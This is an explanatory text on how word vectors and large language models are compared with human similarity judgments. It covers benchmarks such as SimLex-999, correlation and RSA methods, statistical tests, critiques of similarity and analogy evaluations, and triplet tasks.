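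Trying many formats and reporting the best can inflate a score, as the last column shows. Ranjan's top score, 0.692, comes from a format chosen on the same pairs that produced the score, so part of it may be luck. When the format is chosen on WordSim-353 instead, Cohere's model drops to 0.641 and OpenAI's smaller model scores highest. All seven models still beat their bare-word scores, so the main finding holds. WordSim-353 isn't ideal for this because it mostly measures relatedness. It would be better to choose the format, or the layer, on half of SimLex-999 and report the score on the other half.

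### Asking for a rating

Researchers can also skip the vectors and ask an LLM to rate the pair, as they would ask a person. Brans and Bloem (2026), in *Multi-SimLex for Dutch*, used both methods. They had 100 native speakers rate 1,888 Dutch word pairs from 0 to 6, and compared the averages with results from 18 models. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

| Model | Readout | Correlation with people |
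|---|---|---|
| fastText | cosine | 0.485 |
| BERTje (BERT trained on Dutch) | cosine | 0.468 |
| mBERT | cosine | 0.208 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | cosine | 0.186 |
| GPT-4 | prompted rating | 0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | prompted rating | 0.753 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prompted rating | 0.722 |

Judged by cosines alone, contextual models seem no better than fastText. The prompted ratings come much closer to people's, though they remain below the ceiling of about 0.91 implied by the reliability of the Dutch averages (0.82). But the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the readout (cosine or prompted rating). OpenAI has not released GPT-4's internal vectors, so comparing GPT-4's ratings with fastText's cosines changes both the model and the readout.

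Linhardt and colleagues applied both readouts to the same models and found the opposite result for small ones. The task was to decide which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, so guessing would be right half the time. For Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B, cosines agreed with the majority of people on 80% of the items, but the model's own answers agreed on only 48%. Just 1% of its answers had an invalid format, so formatting errors don't explain the gap. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, both methods agreed with the majority on 82% of the items. The small model's vectors evidently contain information about similarity that the model doesn't use when answering questions.

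A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned from text should therefore not rely on its answers alone, at least if the network is small. Someone who plans to use an LLM's ratings in place of human ones should judge it by its answers. In *Prompting Instruction-tuned LLMs for Semantic Similarity Values*, Snelder, Huang and Bloem (2026) asked LLMs to rate the Dutch, English and Mandarin versions of SimLex-999. Giving the models one pair at a time produced higher correlations with human ratings, but the models still didn't reliably separate similarity from relatedness, a problem earlier word vectors also had.

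### Vectors taken while a model names a concept

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, got much better vectors from an LLM by using it as a reverse dictionary. They gave LLaMA3-70B, a large Meta model trained only to predict text, a series of descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the word described. The prompt ended with a new description and an arrow. For the moon, this description might be "Earth's natural satellite". They took the vector from the model's second-to-last layer at the final arrow, where the model is about to produce the word *moon*.

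With 72 examples in the prompt, similarities between these vectors correlated with SimLex-999 ratings at 0.776, against 0.464 for fastText. Xu and colleagues also tested the vectors against people's choices of the odd one out among pictures of three objects. For each triplet, they found the two objects with the most similar vectors and counted the third as the model's choice. LLaMA3-70B matched 52.41% of human choices and fastText 43.49%. Guessing would match 33.3%, and the researchers estimated a ceiling of 67.67% from how much people agree with each other. LLaMA's vectors therefore achieved about 56% of the possible improvement over guessing, and fastText's about 30%.

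The gap on SimLex-999 has several causes besides the model. LLaMA received a definition of each word from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, while fastText had only the word. A definition shows which sense of *bank* or *crane* is meant. The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because DeConf, static vectors that also draw on WordNet, scored only 0.513. BERT was also a stronger baseline than fastText, with a score of 0.581.

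The similarity formula also affected the results. For their main result, Xu and colleagues ranked the coordinates within each vector and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks, rather than the cosine. Ranking prevents a few very large coordinates from dominating. With 48 examples in the prompt, this method gave 0.771 on SimLex-999, while the cosine gave 0.705. With cosines throughout and BERT as the baseline, the advantage of LLaMA's vectors is about 0.12 instead of 0.31.

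On MTurk-771, a relatedness dataset, fastText scored 0.753 with the cosine and LLaMA scored 0.668. With rank correlation instead of the cosine, LLaMA rose to 0.755, about level with fastText. So the new vectors are better at similarity, which earlier models found harder than relatedness, but these results don't show that they are better at relatedness.

### Spearman and Pearson correlations

Once each pair has a human rating and a model score, researchers usually calculate the Spearman correlation between the two. In an invented example, people and a model rank five pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (5). People rank *clothes* and *closet* fourth, but the model ranks them second, which moves two other pairs down by one place.

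| Pair | People's rank | Model's rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coast – shore | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| alligator – crocodile | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| knife – fork | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| clothes – closet | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| hole – agreement | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences sum to 6. For n pairs without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

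which gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. When pairs tie, each gets the average of the ranks they would occupy, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of ranks. This matters most for prompted ratings. An LLM that answers in whole numbers from 0 to 6 can give only seven different scores to 1,888 pairs, so most pairs will be tied with many others.

The Spearman correlation suits cosines because it uses only the ranking of the word pairs. A cosine of 0.6 doesn't correspond to any fixed rating, and doubling the cosine need not mean doubling the rating. The correlation is 1 if the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the human ratings.

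However, because Spearman ignores the scale, it also ignores the size of each error. Suppose that people's averages for the five pairs were 9.0, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 0.3, and that a model gave 9.0, 5.0, 4.9, 5.1 and 0.3. The ranks would be the same as in the table, so ρ would still be 0.70, although the model is never off by more than 0.2 points. The Pearson correlation would be above 0.999. Pearson is therefore better when the distances between ratings matter and the relation should be a straight line, for instance when an LLM's ratings are meant to replace people's ratings on the same scale. But a few extreme values or a curved relation can distort the Pearson correlation.

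Neither correlation detects a constant error. A model that rates every pair two points too high gets a perfect score on both, so anyone who needs the model to predict the actual ratings should also report the average size of the error.

### Comparing whole tables of distances

Sometimes researchers have vectors from both people and the model. For example, in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, each of the 766 words has ten ratings from each person and each LLM. RSA compares such data in four steps.

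1. Choose words for which both people and the model have data.
2. For the people, calculate the distance between every two words and enter it in a table with a row and a column for each word. Do the same for the model.
3. Keep only the half of each table above the diagonal, since the distance from *lemon* to *lime* is the same as from *lime* to *lemon*. With 766 words, this leaves 766 × 765 / 2 = 292,995 distances.
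4. Write each half-table out as a list and correlate the two lists. Schiekiera and colleagues use Pearson for this step, and Xu and colleagues use Spearman.

RSA doesn't match individual coordinates, so it can compare ten ratings per word with an LLM vector of several thousand numbers. It can also compare vectors from the same model, and Xu and colleagues used it to check how much their vectors depended on the number of examples in the prompt. Compared with vectors from prompts with 120 examples, vectors from prompts with one example scored 0.800 and those from prompts with 24 scored 0.970, so adding more than 24 changed little.

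Most of the distances in such a table are between largely unrelated words, so a model can get a fairly high RSA score by separating animals from tools even if it distinguishes poorly between animals. Nearest-neighbour overlap tests finer distinctions. For each word, it finds the k closest words in each set of vectors and calculates what share of them are the same.

RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap can lead to different conclusions. Schiekiera and colleagues compared the internal vectors of LLMs with the models' choices and with their free associations. By RSA, the vectors agreed far better with the choices (0.43) than with the associations (0.18). The overlap for the five nearest neighbours was nearly the same, at 0.20 for choices and 0.18 for associations.

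Procrustes analysis compares two sets of vectors directly. It rotates and rescales one set to bring each word as close as possible to the same word in the other set, then measures the remaining distance. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses it to compare 30-number vectors derived from LLMs' choices among three items with vectors that another team derived from human choices. The result is an R², the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for after fitting.

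Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitting. If X and Y are tables with one row per word, and each column has an average of zero, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors doesn't change it. Vulić and colleagues used CKA to compare BERT's layers with each other, and they caution that layers with similar structure can differ in how well they match human judgments. Between the fifth and eighth layers, the correlation with English similarity ratings fell from 0.484 to 0.402.

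### Missing words

A model may have no vector for some of the words that people rated. The missing words are usually rare, and pairs of rare words are often harder for a model, so dropping these pairs can raise the score of a model with a small vocabulary. To compare several models fairly, researchers can score them all on the pairs that every model covers and report how many pairs remain.

The alternative is to supply the missing vector, as fastText does from a word's spelling. When Vulić and colleagues found no sentences containing a word, they used BERT's vector for the bare word. This kept all the pairs, but the score then combined vectors obtained in two different ways. Schiekiera and colleagues instead limited their vocabulary to nouns for which they could find 50 sentences, so their results apply only to frequent nouns.

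Prompted models also leave gaps, because they sometimes refuse to answer or don't follow the required format. Linhardt and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong, so Apple's OpenELM models, which almost never followed the format, scored 0% when prompted. Their vectors, however, agreed with human judgments on 77% to 82% of the items. A score of 0% on a task with two options doesn't measure a model's knowledge of word meaning, so researchers should report the share of invalid answers separately.

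### Confidence intervals and tests

Xu and colleagues give a margin of ±0.007 for their correlation of 0.776. It comes from five runs with different examples in the prompt, so it shows how much the choice of examples matters. A different set of word pairs would also change the score, and for that a standard approximation gives a wider interval. It converts the correlation to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

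which has a standard error of about √(1.06 / (n − 3)) for n pairs. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval. For 0.776 on 999 pairs, the interval is about 0.75 to 0.80, and for fastText's 0.464 it is 0.41 to 0.51. The two are far apart, so the choice of pairs cannot explain the difference. With only the 65 pairs of RG-65, a correlation of 0.464 would have an interval from 0.24 to 0.64, too wide to separate most models.

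Bootstrapping gives an interval without this formula. A program draws 999 pairs at random, with replacement, from the 999 in the dataset, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the correlation and repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the correlations form the interval.

Both methods treat the pairs as independent, but pairs often share words. Each of the 1,028 words in SimLex-999 appears about twice on average, and each verb in SimVerb-3500 appears more than eight times. One poor vector can therefore affect several pairs, so the interval is somewhat too narrow. The problem is much worse in RSA, where each of 766 words contributes to 765 distances. A common solution is to shuffle the word labels of one table many times and count how often the shuffled table agrees with the other table at least as well as the original does.

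Comparing two models on the same pairs requires a different test, because the two scores are not independent. Both use the same human ratings, and a pair that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Two models can therefore differ reliably even if their confidence intervals overlap. In 1980 the psychologist James Steiger recommended a test devised by E. J. Williams for this situation:

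t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two models' correlations with the human ratings, m is the average of r₁ and r₂, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two models' scores. D is 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. In a large sample, a value of t above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test is meant for Pearson correlations and is only approximate for Spearman correlations.

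In the Dutch results, fastText (0.485) scores slightly higher than BERTje (0.468) on 1,888 pairs. If the two models' cosines correlate at 0.5, t is 0.87. Even if they correlate at 0.9, which is unlikely for such different models, t is only 1.89, so their order is uncertain. GPT-4's lead over both is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of pairs. Instead of using the formula, researchers can bootstrap the difference, using the same randomly drawn pairs for both models each time. For right-or-wrong answers, as in tasks with three items, McNemar's test compares the number of questions that only the first model got right with the number that only the second got right.

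A significance test can also be misleading if it treats related comparisons as independent observations. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* reports that larger LLMs agree more closely with people, with p = 0.000025. The test appears to treat the comparisons of five models with 20 people as 100 independent observations. But there are only five models, and they differ in more than size. The small p-value is good evidence that the pattern holds across raters for these five models, but much weaker evidence that a sixth, larger model would agree with people even more closely.

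## What a high score on a similarity benchmark does not show

A model can score well on SimLex-999, with a narrow confidence interval, and still be a poor choice for an application or a poor guide to what people know about words. Most of the reasons were published in 2015 and 2016, when researchers routinely used similarity ratings to show that their new word vectors were better. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) collected the objections in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* and called the practice "not sustainable". Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016) raised some of the same objections in *A critique of word similarity as a method for evaluating distributional semantic models* but wanted to keep the ratings for limited purposes.

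### Comparisons with no right answer

Batchkarov and colleagues argue that whether words are similar depends on the purpose. *Good acting* and *cluttered set* express opposite opinions of a play, so a program that sorts reviews into good and bad should keep them apart, but one that looks for theatre news should treat them as alike. Benchmark datasets also differ in what they measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, *chicken* and *rice* score 0.68 in MEN, which measures relatedness, and 0.14 in SimLex-999.

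Clear instructions can help raters separate similarity from relatedness, but don't explain how to compare pairs of different kinds. Gladkova and Drozd (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluations of Word Embeddings*, point out that WordSim-353 gives 8.42 to *money* and *dollar* but 6.85 to *tiger* and *mammal*, although a dollar is a kind of money just as a tiger is a kind of mammal. They suspect that raters respond to how common or typical the words are and how quickly one brings the other to mind.

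SimLex-999 has the same problem. *Smart* and *dumb* score 0.55 and *winter* and *summer* 2.38, though both pairs are opposites. Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task and Performance Measure*, note that a similar gap is meaningful elsewhere in the dataset, where *cab* is rated closer to *taxi* (9.2) than to *car* (7.42). A model that ranks *smart* and *dumb* above *winter* and *summer* gets a lower score, although in their view there is no right order for these two pairs.

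Individual raters also disagree. The 13 people who rated *tiger* and *cat* for WordSim-353 gave scores from 5 to 9 out of 10. Two of MEN's creators each rated all 3,000 of its pairs on a seven-point scale, and they differed by more than two points on 313 of them. Batchkarov and colleagues conclude that people agree less about similarity than about most other labels in language research, such as whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers compare a model with the average rating, which reduces the effect of this disagreement on its score. If large panels consistently rate *winter* and *summer* higher than *smart* and *dumb*, that reflects how people judge similarity, and a psychologist may want a model to predict it, though an engineer has little reason to care about it.

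Avraham and Goldberg propose a different kind of test. Raters compare only pairs that share a word and a relation, such as *singer*–*performer* and *singer*–*person*, and a comparison counts for more when the raters agree more. If a share R of them rank the first pair higher, the comparison has the weight |2R − 1|. The model's score is the total weight of the comparisons it gets right divided by the total weight of all comparisons.

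Suppose that 90% of raters place *singer*–*performer* above *singer*–*person*, and 51% place *singer*–*musician* above *singer*–*performer*. Weighting each comparison by the majority's margin gives weights of 0.8 and 0.02. A model that matches the majority only on the first comparison scores 0.8 / 0.82 ≈ 0.98, and one that matches it only on the second scores about 0.02. The near-tie has little effect on the score, whereas a Spearman correlation with the average ratings ignores how many raters supported each ordering.

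### Small samples and no held-out data

Batchkarov and colleagues tested how much a score depends on the choice of word pairs. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia and scored it on 500 bootstrap samples of each dataset. On the 30 Miller and Charles pairs, its correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.95. Random vectors reached 0.55 in one sample. The ranges for word2vec were much narrower on SimLex-999 (0.23 to 0.39) and MEN (0.64 to 0.70).

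Batchkarov and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to the word2vec vectors. A usable dataset should give lower scores as the vectors get worse. The three larger datasets did, but on RG-65 and the Miller and Charles pairs the score sometimes rose. These two datasets are therefore too small for comparing models. Even on the larger ones, the researchers doubt that differences of less than 0.02, which some papers had reported as progress, are statistically significant.

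Faruqui and colleagues add that similarity datasets have no official split between pairs for tuning a model and pairs for testing it. A researcher who tries several corpora and settings and keeps the version with the best SimLex-999 score has tuned the model to the test, perhaps unintentionally. For example, Ranjan's top score fell when the input format was chosen using another dataset.

Splitting each dataset would help, but the ten that Faruqui and colleagues list have only 781 pairs on average, and smaller parts would give less stable scores. Some researchers instead adjust their vectors on one similarity dataset and report results on the others. Researchers could also choose the settings that do best on average across many tasks.

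### Predicting performance in applications

Engineers use similarity scores mainly as a quick substitute for testing vectors in an application. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016) tested whether this substitute works in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*. They trained nine versions of word2vec on 3.8 billion words of text, varying only the context window (the number of words on each side that count as a word's neighbours) from 1 to 30. They scored each version on similarity datasets and then used its vectors in programs for labelling parts of speech, dividing sentences into short phrases (chunking) and finding names.

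These are the results for three of the nine windows. Dataset figures are Spearman correlations, and task figures are accuracy or F1, with a maximum of 1.

| Test | Window 1 | Window 5 | Window 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.621 | 0.673 | 0.698 |
| MEN | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.271 |
| Parts of speech | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.953 |
| Chunking | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.860 |
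| Finding names | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.837 |

Wider windows raised the scores on WordSim-353 and MEN but made the vectors worse at all three tasks. Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo ranked the nine versions of the vectors by their scores on each dataset and each task, then correlated the rankings. Six of the eight datasets correlated negatively with every task. MEN's correlations were between −0.83 and −0.98, so choosing vectors by their MEN score would have given worse results than choosing at random. MTurk-771 had weak positive correlations (0.27 to 0.37), and only SimLex-999 predicted task performance well (0.85 to 1.00).

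The researchers attribute this to the different information that narrow and wide windows capture. In *Australian scientist discovers star with telescope*, a window of one word on each side of *discovers* contains *scientist* and *star*, which show how the verb fits into a sentence. A wide window also contains *telescope*, which shows the topic. Wide windows therefore give words on the same topic similar vectors, which raises the score on a relatedness dataset. Part-of-speech tagging depends more on a word's grammatical role, and so does SimLex-999 to some extent, because words that can replace each other usually have the same role.

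However, a correlation of 1.00 across nine versions that differ only in window size is weak evidence that SimLex-999 predicts performance in general. Scores on SimLex-999 and on chunking both fall steadily as the window widens, and any other quantity that fell in the same way would also have correlated perfectly with the chunking scores.

In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) ran a broader test with 60 sets of vectors from GloVe and two forms of word2vec, each with four kinds of context and five vector lengths. Similarity scores again had low correlations with performance on the same three labelling tasks, this time for SimLex-999 too. But they did correlate with performance on all five other tasks, which included judging whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another.

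Rogers and colleagues also examined each word's nearest neighbours. Vectors did better on the labelling tasks when more of those neighbours had the same part of speech or grammatical form as the word. They did better on the other tasks when more neighbours were linked to the word by meaning, such as synonyms. A similarity score can therefore help an engineer whose application depends mainly on meaning. The researchers acknowledge that training the same model twice can give a word different neighbours, and that they had only one run of each model.

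A model's advantage on a similarity benchmark may carry over to one task but not to another. *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compares six kinds of vectors, including CBOW, a form of word2vec, and random projection, a crude method that compresses word counts using random numbers. CBOW scored 0.640 on WordSim-353 and random projection scored 0.195. CBOW was also clearly better at classifying film reviews, with an F1 of 75.8 against 63.0, but the two were almost equal on chunking, at 93.93 and 93.90. A program that simply counted the words in each review scored 88.9 on the film reviews, higher than with any of the vectors, including those with the best similarity score.

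A psychologist who wants to predict people's judgments has little reason to care whether the same vectors also help a program find names. For that purpose, the more serious objections are about why a model agrees with the ratings.

### Word frequency

One possible reason is that vectors contain information about how common each word is. Schnabel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell common words from rare ones using only their vectors, all scaled to the same length. With GloVe vectors, the classifier was right nearly every time when the dividing line was 1,000 occurrences in the corpus or fewer. CBOW's vectors contained much less of this information, so the amount must depend on the method and not only on the language. Yet CBOW and GloVe were the two best models on the similarity tests.

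Word frequency also affects which words are close together. For one of the six models, Schnabel and colleagues listed the 1,000 nearest neighbours of every word in WordSim-353 and found that a neighbour's place in the list was strongly related to its frequency. Faruqui and colleagues conclude that two words of similar frequency can have a higher cosine similarity than their meanings justify. Some words, known as hubs, are close to very many others.

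The effects of word frequency on cosines could lower a model's score by adding noise, but they could also raise it. If Gladkova and Drozd are right that people rate pairs partly by how common the words are, a model with a similar bias will agree with human ratings for a reason unrelated to meaning. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much agreement remains after they account for the frequencies of both words.

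### What a cosine cannot express

The cosine of *A* and *B* always equals the cosine of *B* and *A*, but people's similarity judgments are not always symmetric. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people preferred saying that North Korea is similar to China over saying that China is similar to North Korea. People usually put the less prominent item first.

Tversky also argued that two items can both be similar to a third yet have little in common with each other, whereas two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union in its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. Cosine similarity between word vectors cannot fully reproduce this pattern, because the angle between two vectors can be no larger than the sum of their angles to a third.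 If the first two pairs each have a cosine of 0.9, their angles are about 25.8°. The angle for the third pair is then at most 51.7°, so its cosine is at least 0.62.

A dataset with one number per pair does not record whether people's judgments change with the order of the words, so a model can score perfectly on it without capturing that asymmetry. Cosine similarity is always symmetric, but other measures computed from the same model may not be. Word2vec, for example, can estimate how likely *leash* is to occur near *dog* and how likely *dog* is to occur near *leash*, and the two probabilities can differ.

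Opposites are a more common source of error. ConceptNet's vectors, which combine text with a database of word relations, correlate with the SimVerb-3500 ratings at 0.572, or at 0.675 when opposites and near-opposites are left out. For the SimLex-999 verbs, leaving them out raises the correlation from 0.533 to 0.706, although they make up only about a tenth of the pairs.

The vectors may not be at fault when opposites get high cosine similarities. *Hot* and *cold* are alike in almost every respect, since both are adjectives that describe the temperature of food, weather and water. The cosine uses all of the vectors' coordinates, while people who see the two words side by side may attend mainly to the one way they differ. When people rate separate features of words instead of overall similarity, opposites come out almost as similar as synonyms. Researchers have also trained programs to tell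 opposites from synonyms using word vectors, which suggests that the vectors contain some information about the difference that is not reflected in the cosine.

Words with several meanings cause a different problem, because a static vector mixes the meanings in proportion to their use in the corpus. Faruqui and colleagues note that WordSim-353 gives *bank* and *money* a score of 8.5, based on the financial meaning of *bank*. In a much simplified model, let the financial meaning be (1, 0) and the river meaning (0, 1), and suppose that 80% of uses are financial. The vector for *bank* is then (0.8, 0.2), and its cosine is 0.97 with a purely financial word but 0.24 with a purely river-related one. People who see *bank* next to *river* can switch to the river meaning.

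One way to handle words with several meanings is to show raters each word in a sentence, as in a 2012 dataset from Stanford. Another is to improve the model's vectors. For the contextual model ERNIE, averaging a verb's vectors over sentences from Wikipedia raises the correlation with SimVerb-3500 (excluding opposites) by about 0.05 compared with using the verb alone. Using example sentences from a dictionary increases the gain to 0.12. Making a separate vector for each meaning and comparing the two closest meanings increases it only slightly, to 0.13. Verbs with many meanings benefit most, but most of the overall improvement comes from good example sentences rather than from separating the meanings.

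### Analogy tests

After word2vec appeared, many researchers also tested vectors on analogies. To complete *man is to woman as king is to …*, a program calculates

*woman* − *man* + *king*

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. If it finds *queen*, the step from *man* to *woman* seems to match the step from *king* to *queen*, so that the four words form a parallelogram. The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed this as a theory of human analogy in 1973.

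But the program can find *queen* even if the two steps don't match. If all the vectors have length 1, the cosine of a candidate *x* with the result is proportional to

cos(*x*, *woman*) − cos(*x*, *man*) + cos(*x*, *king*)

The program therefore picks a word that is similar to *woman* and *king* and less similar to *man*. Faruqui and colleagues conclude that the objections to similarity tests apply to analogies too. Across the 60 sets of vectors that Rogers and colleagues tested, analogy scores correlated highly with similarity scores, so analogies provide little independent evidence.

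In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) measured how often a program could solve an analogy using only part of it. For "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", one baseline ignores *man* and looks for the word closest to *woman* + *king*. Another returns the nearest neighbour of *king*. He also reversed each problem, which shouldn't affect accuracy if the differences between word vectors are consistent. The table gives the share of correct answers for word2vec with a window of five words.

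| Relation | Full method | First word ignored | Nearest neighbour of third word | Full method, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| US city and state | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Male and female | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Singular and plural | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Adjective and superlative | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

For plurals, the full method hardly improves on choosing the nearest neighbour, so a high score mostly reflects how close *bananas* is to *banana*. The full method scores lower on superlatives, but that score is much better evidence of a consistent step from one word to the other. The drop for US cities need not indicate a flaw in the model, since a city is in only one state but a state has many cities.

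All these scores depend on a rule that stops the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. Without the rule, accuracy falls to almost zero, because in 93% of cases the word nearest to the result is the third word (*king* in the example). People would exclude *king* too, but if the step from *man* to *woman* is so short that the result stays nearest to *king*, finding *queen* is weak evidence that the vectors represent the relation.

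The baselines can also change which model looks best. Linzen's vectors with a window of two words had the lowest overall accuracy, 0.53, against 0.60 for five words and 0.58 for ten. But they beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by the most, 0.42, compared with 0.36 for five words and 0.33 for ten.

These analogy tests have a single correct answer to each question, so they don't show how people complete analogies. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, collected about 30 human answers to each of several hundred analogies and checked how highly different rules ranked those answers among the two to three million words in the models' vocabularies. Ranking words by their similarity to the third word worked slightly better than the parallelogram rule. Where the two rules differed, the similarity rule ranked 54% of the human answers higher with word2vec and 57% with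 GloVe. For the most common answer to each question, the two rules did about equally well.

People completing an analogy in a hurry might settle for a word that merely resembles the third one, so in a second experiment Peterson and colleagues asked 665 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation in one pair of words was to the relation in another. They compared the ratings with the similarity between the two pairs' difference vectors, such as *tractor* − *farmer* and *baton* − *conductor*. Agreement was best for relations like this one, between a person and a tool. Cosine similarity failed completely for synonyms and opposites. The distance between the difference vectors gave better results for opposites, but no single measure worked well for all ten types of relation. The ratings also broke the rules of symmetry and distance, as Tversky's examples had for single items.

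*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* defends the theory by separating how people produce analogies from how they judge them. Its 390 raters preferred the answers of five of the six LLMs to human answers, though by no more than 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. For *diary is to person as crown is to …*, raters gave *monarch* 4.00 and *king*, the best human answer, 3.50. Answers that came closer to completing a parallelogram in GloVe's vectors got higher ratings. The LLMs' advantage disappeared when only the most common answers from each side were compared, so it came largely from the many weak, uncommon human answers.

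This explains why human answers fit the parallelogram poorly, but it doesn't fully resolve the earlier problem. In the second experiment by Peterson and colleagues, people judged relations instead of producing them, and the parallelogram still failed for some relations. The parallelogram may describe what makes a good answer for certain relations without being a general theory of analogy.

### When a model matches the average rater

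The LLaMA3-70B vectors that Xu and colleagues extracted match the average SimLex-999 ratings about as well as a typical rater does. Avraham and Goldberg observed in 2016 that, on most older datasets, the best models already agreed with human ratings as well as raters agreed with each other, even though the models' output made it obvious that they were worse than people.

The human ceiling is higher than the agreement between raters, so models can still improve. If the ceiling is about 0.96, as estimated for verbs, a perfect model would account for 0.96² ≈ 92% of the variance in the ranks, compared with about 60% for the LLaMA vectors. But a model can also score higher without better knowledge of meaning, by learning the conventions of SimLex-999, such as low scores for opposites and middling scores for pairs like *knife* and *fork*. An LLM may also have seen the published ratings during training.

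Scores for subsets of the pairs are more informative than one overall score. Hill and colleagues marked the 333 SimLex pairs that people associate most strongly. A model that rates related words as similar should do worst on these. Separate results for opposites, rare words and words with several meanings would show where a model's ratings differ from people's. But small subsets give imprecise scores. A correlation of 0.40 on 333 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.49.

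Where the individual ratings are available, researchers could also check whether a model is less certain about the pairs that divide people.

### Keeping or retiring the benchmarks

Faruqui and colleagues recommend testing vectors in the application itself until someone finds a better general test. They accept that different applications will then favour different vectors, because the vectors contain different kinds of information. Gladkova and Drozd would give up the search for the best vectors and describe what each set is good and bad at. These arguments are strong ones for engineers. Publishing a ranking by SimLex-999 score encourages people to adjust their models to 999 pairs, and the results from Rogers and colleagues suggest that the ranking would be little help in choosing vectors for labelling tasks.

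Batchkarov and colleagues would keep similarity ratings as a quick, approximate check in the early stages of building a model. A low score is more useful than a high one for this purpose. Voyage-3's very low score on bare words, for example, revealed a problem with the input format. Checking that a model meets a minimum standard doesn't require a dataset that can distinguish between two good models.

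Some evidence also suggests that the ratings measure what they are supposed to. Schnabel and colleagues took 100 words and found each one's nearest, fifth-nearest and fiftieth-nearest neighbours in all six models. They then showed people the six models' candidates and asked which was most similar to the original word. People only compared candidates for the same word, so they never had to decide whether a dog is more like a cat than a banana is like an apple. CBOW won most often overall and random projection least often, and the order of the models broadly matched their order on the existing datasets. CBOW did best on the nearest neighbours, but GloVe did better on the fiftieth, a difference that a single score would not show.

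## Comparing models with people through choices among three items

Like Schnabel and colleagues, psychologists often ask people to compare candidates instead of rating pairs, usually three items at a time. These triplet tasks have produced some of the largest collections of human similarity judgments, and an LLM can do them when given nearly the same instructions as a person.

### Choosing instead of rating

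Suppose two people rate pairs of words from 0 to 6. One gives *lemon* and *lime* a 6 and *lemon* and *banana* a 4. The other, who uses high numbers sparingly, gives them 4 and 2. The average of their ratings reflects their habits with the scale as well as their judgments of the words. SimLex-999 tries to correct for such habits by shifting some raters' scores by a point. When asked whether *lime* or *banana* is closer to *lemon*, both people choose *lime*, so no correction is necessary. *The Three Terms Task* (Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues, 2023) adds that a choice also avoids the problem of raters whose standards drift during a session.

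The third item supplies a context for comparing the other two. Borghesani and colleagues give the example of *coffee*, which goes with *cup* if the alternative is *plate* but not if it is *bean*. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people looking at photographs judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when the alternative was tin.

These examples don't prove that the third item changes how similar the other two seem. *Coffee* may be closest to *bean*, then to *cup*, then to *plate*, whichever items appear together. But a third item can draw attention to a property, as a canary might draw attention to the colour of a lemon. Researchers therefore show each pair with many different third items, and count two items as similar if people often put them together.

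A single choice doesn't record how much closer one item is than another, so the method needs many choices. The method also leaves open what kind of similarity people should judge, unless the instructions specify it. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* used separate instructions for judging objects by appearance, by concept and by context.

### Odd-one-out and anchored choice

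In the odd-one-out task, people pick which of three items is least like the other two, so guessing is right a third of the time. In an anchored choice, one item is the anchor and people decide which of the other two is closer to it, so guessing is right half the time.

An accuracy of 60% is therefore much better in the odd-one-out task than in an anchored choice. It is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score in the first task, (60 − 33.3) / 66.7, but only 20% in the second, (60 − 50) / 50.

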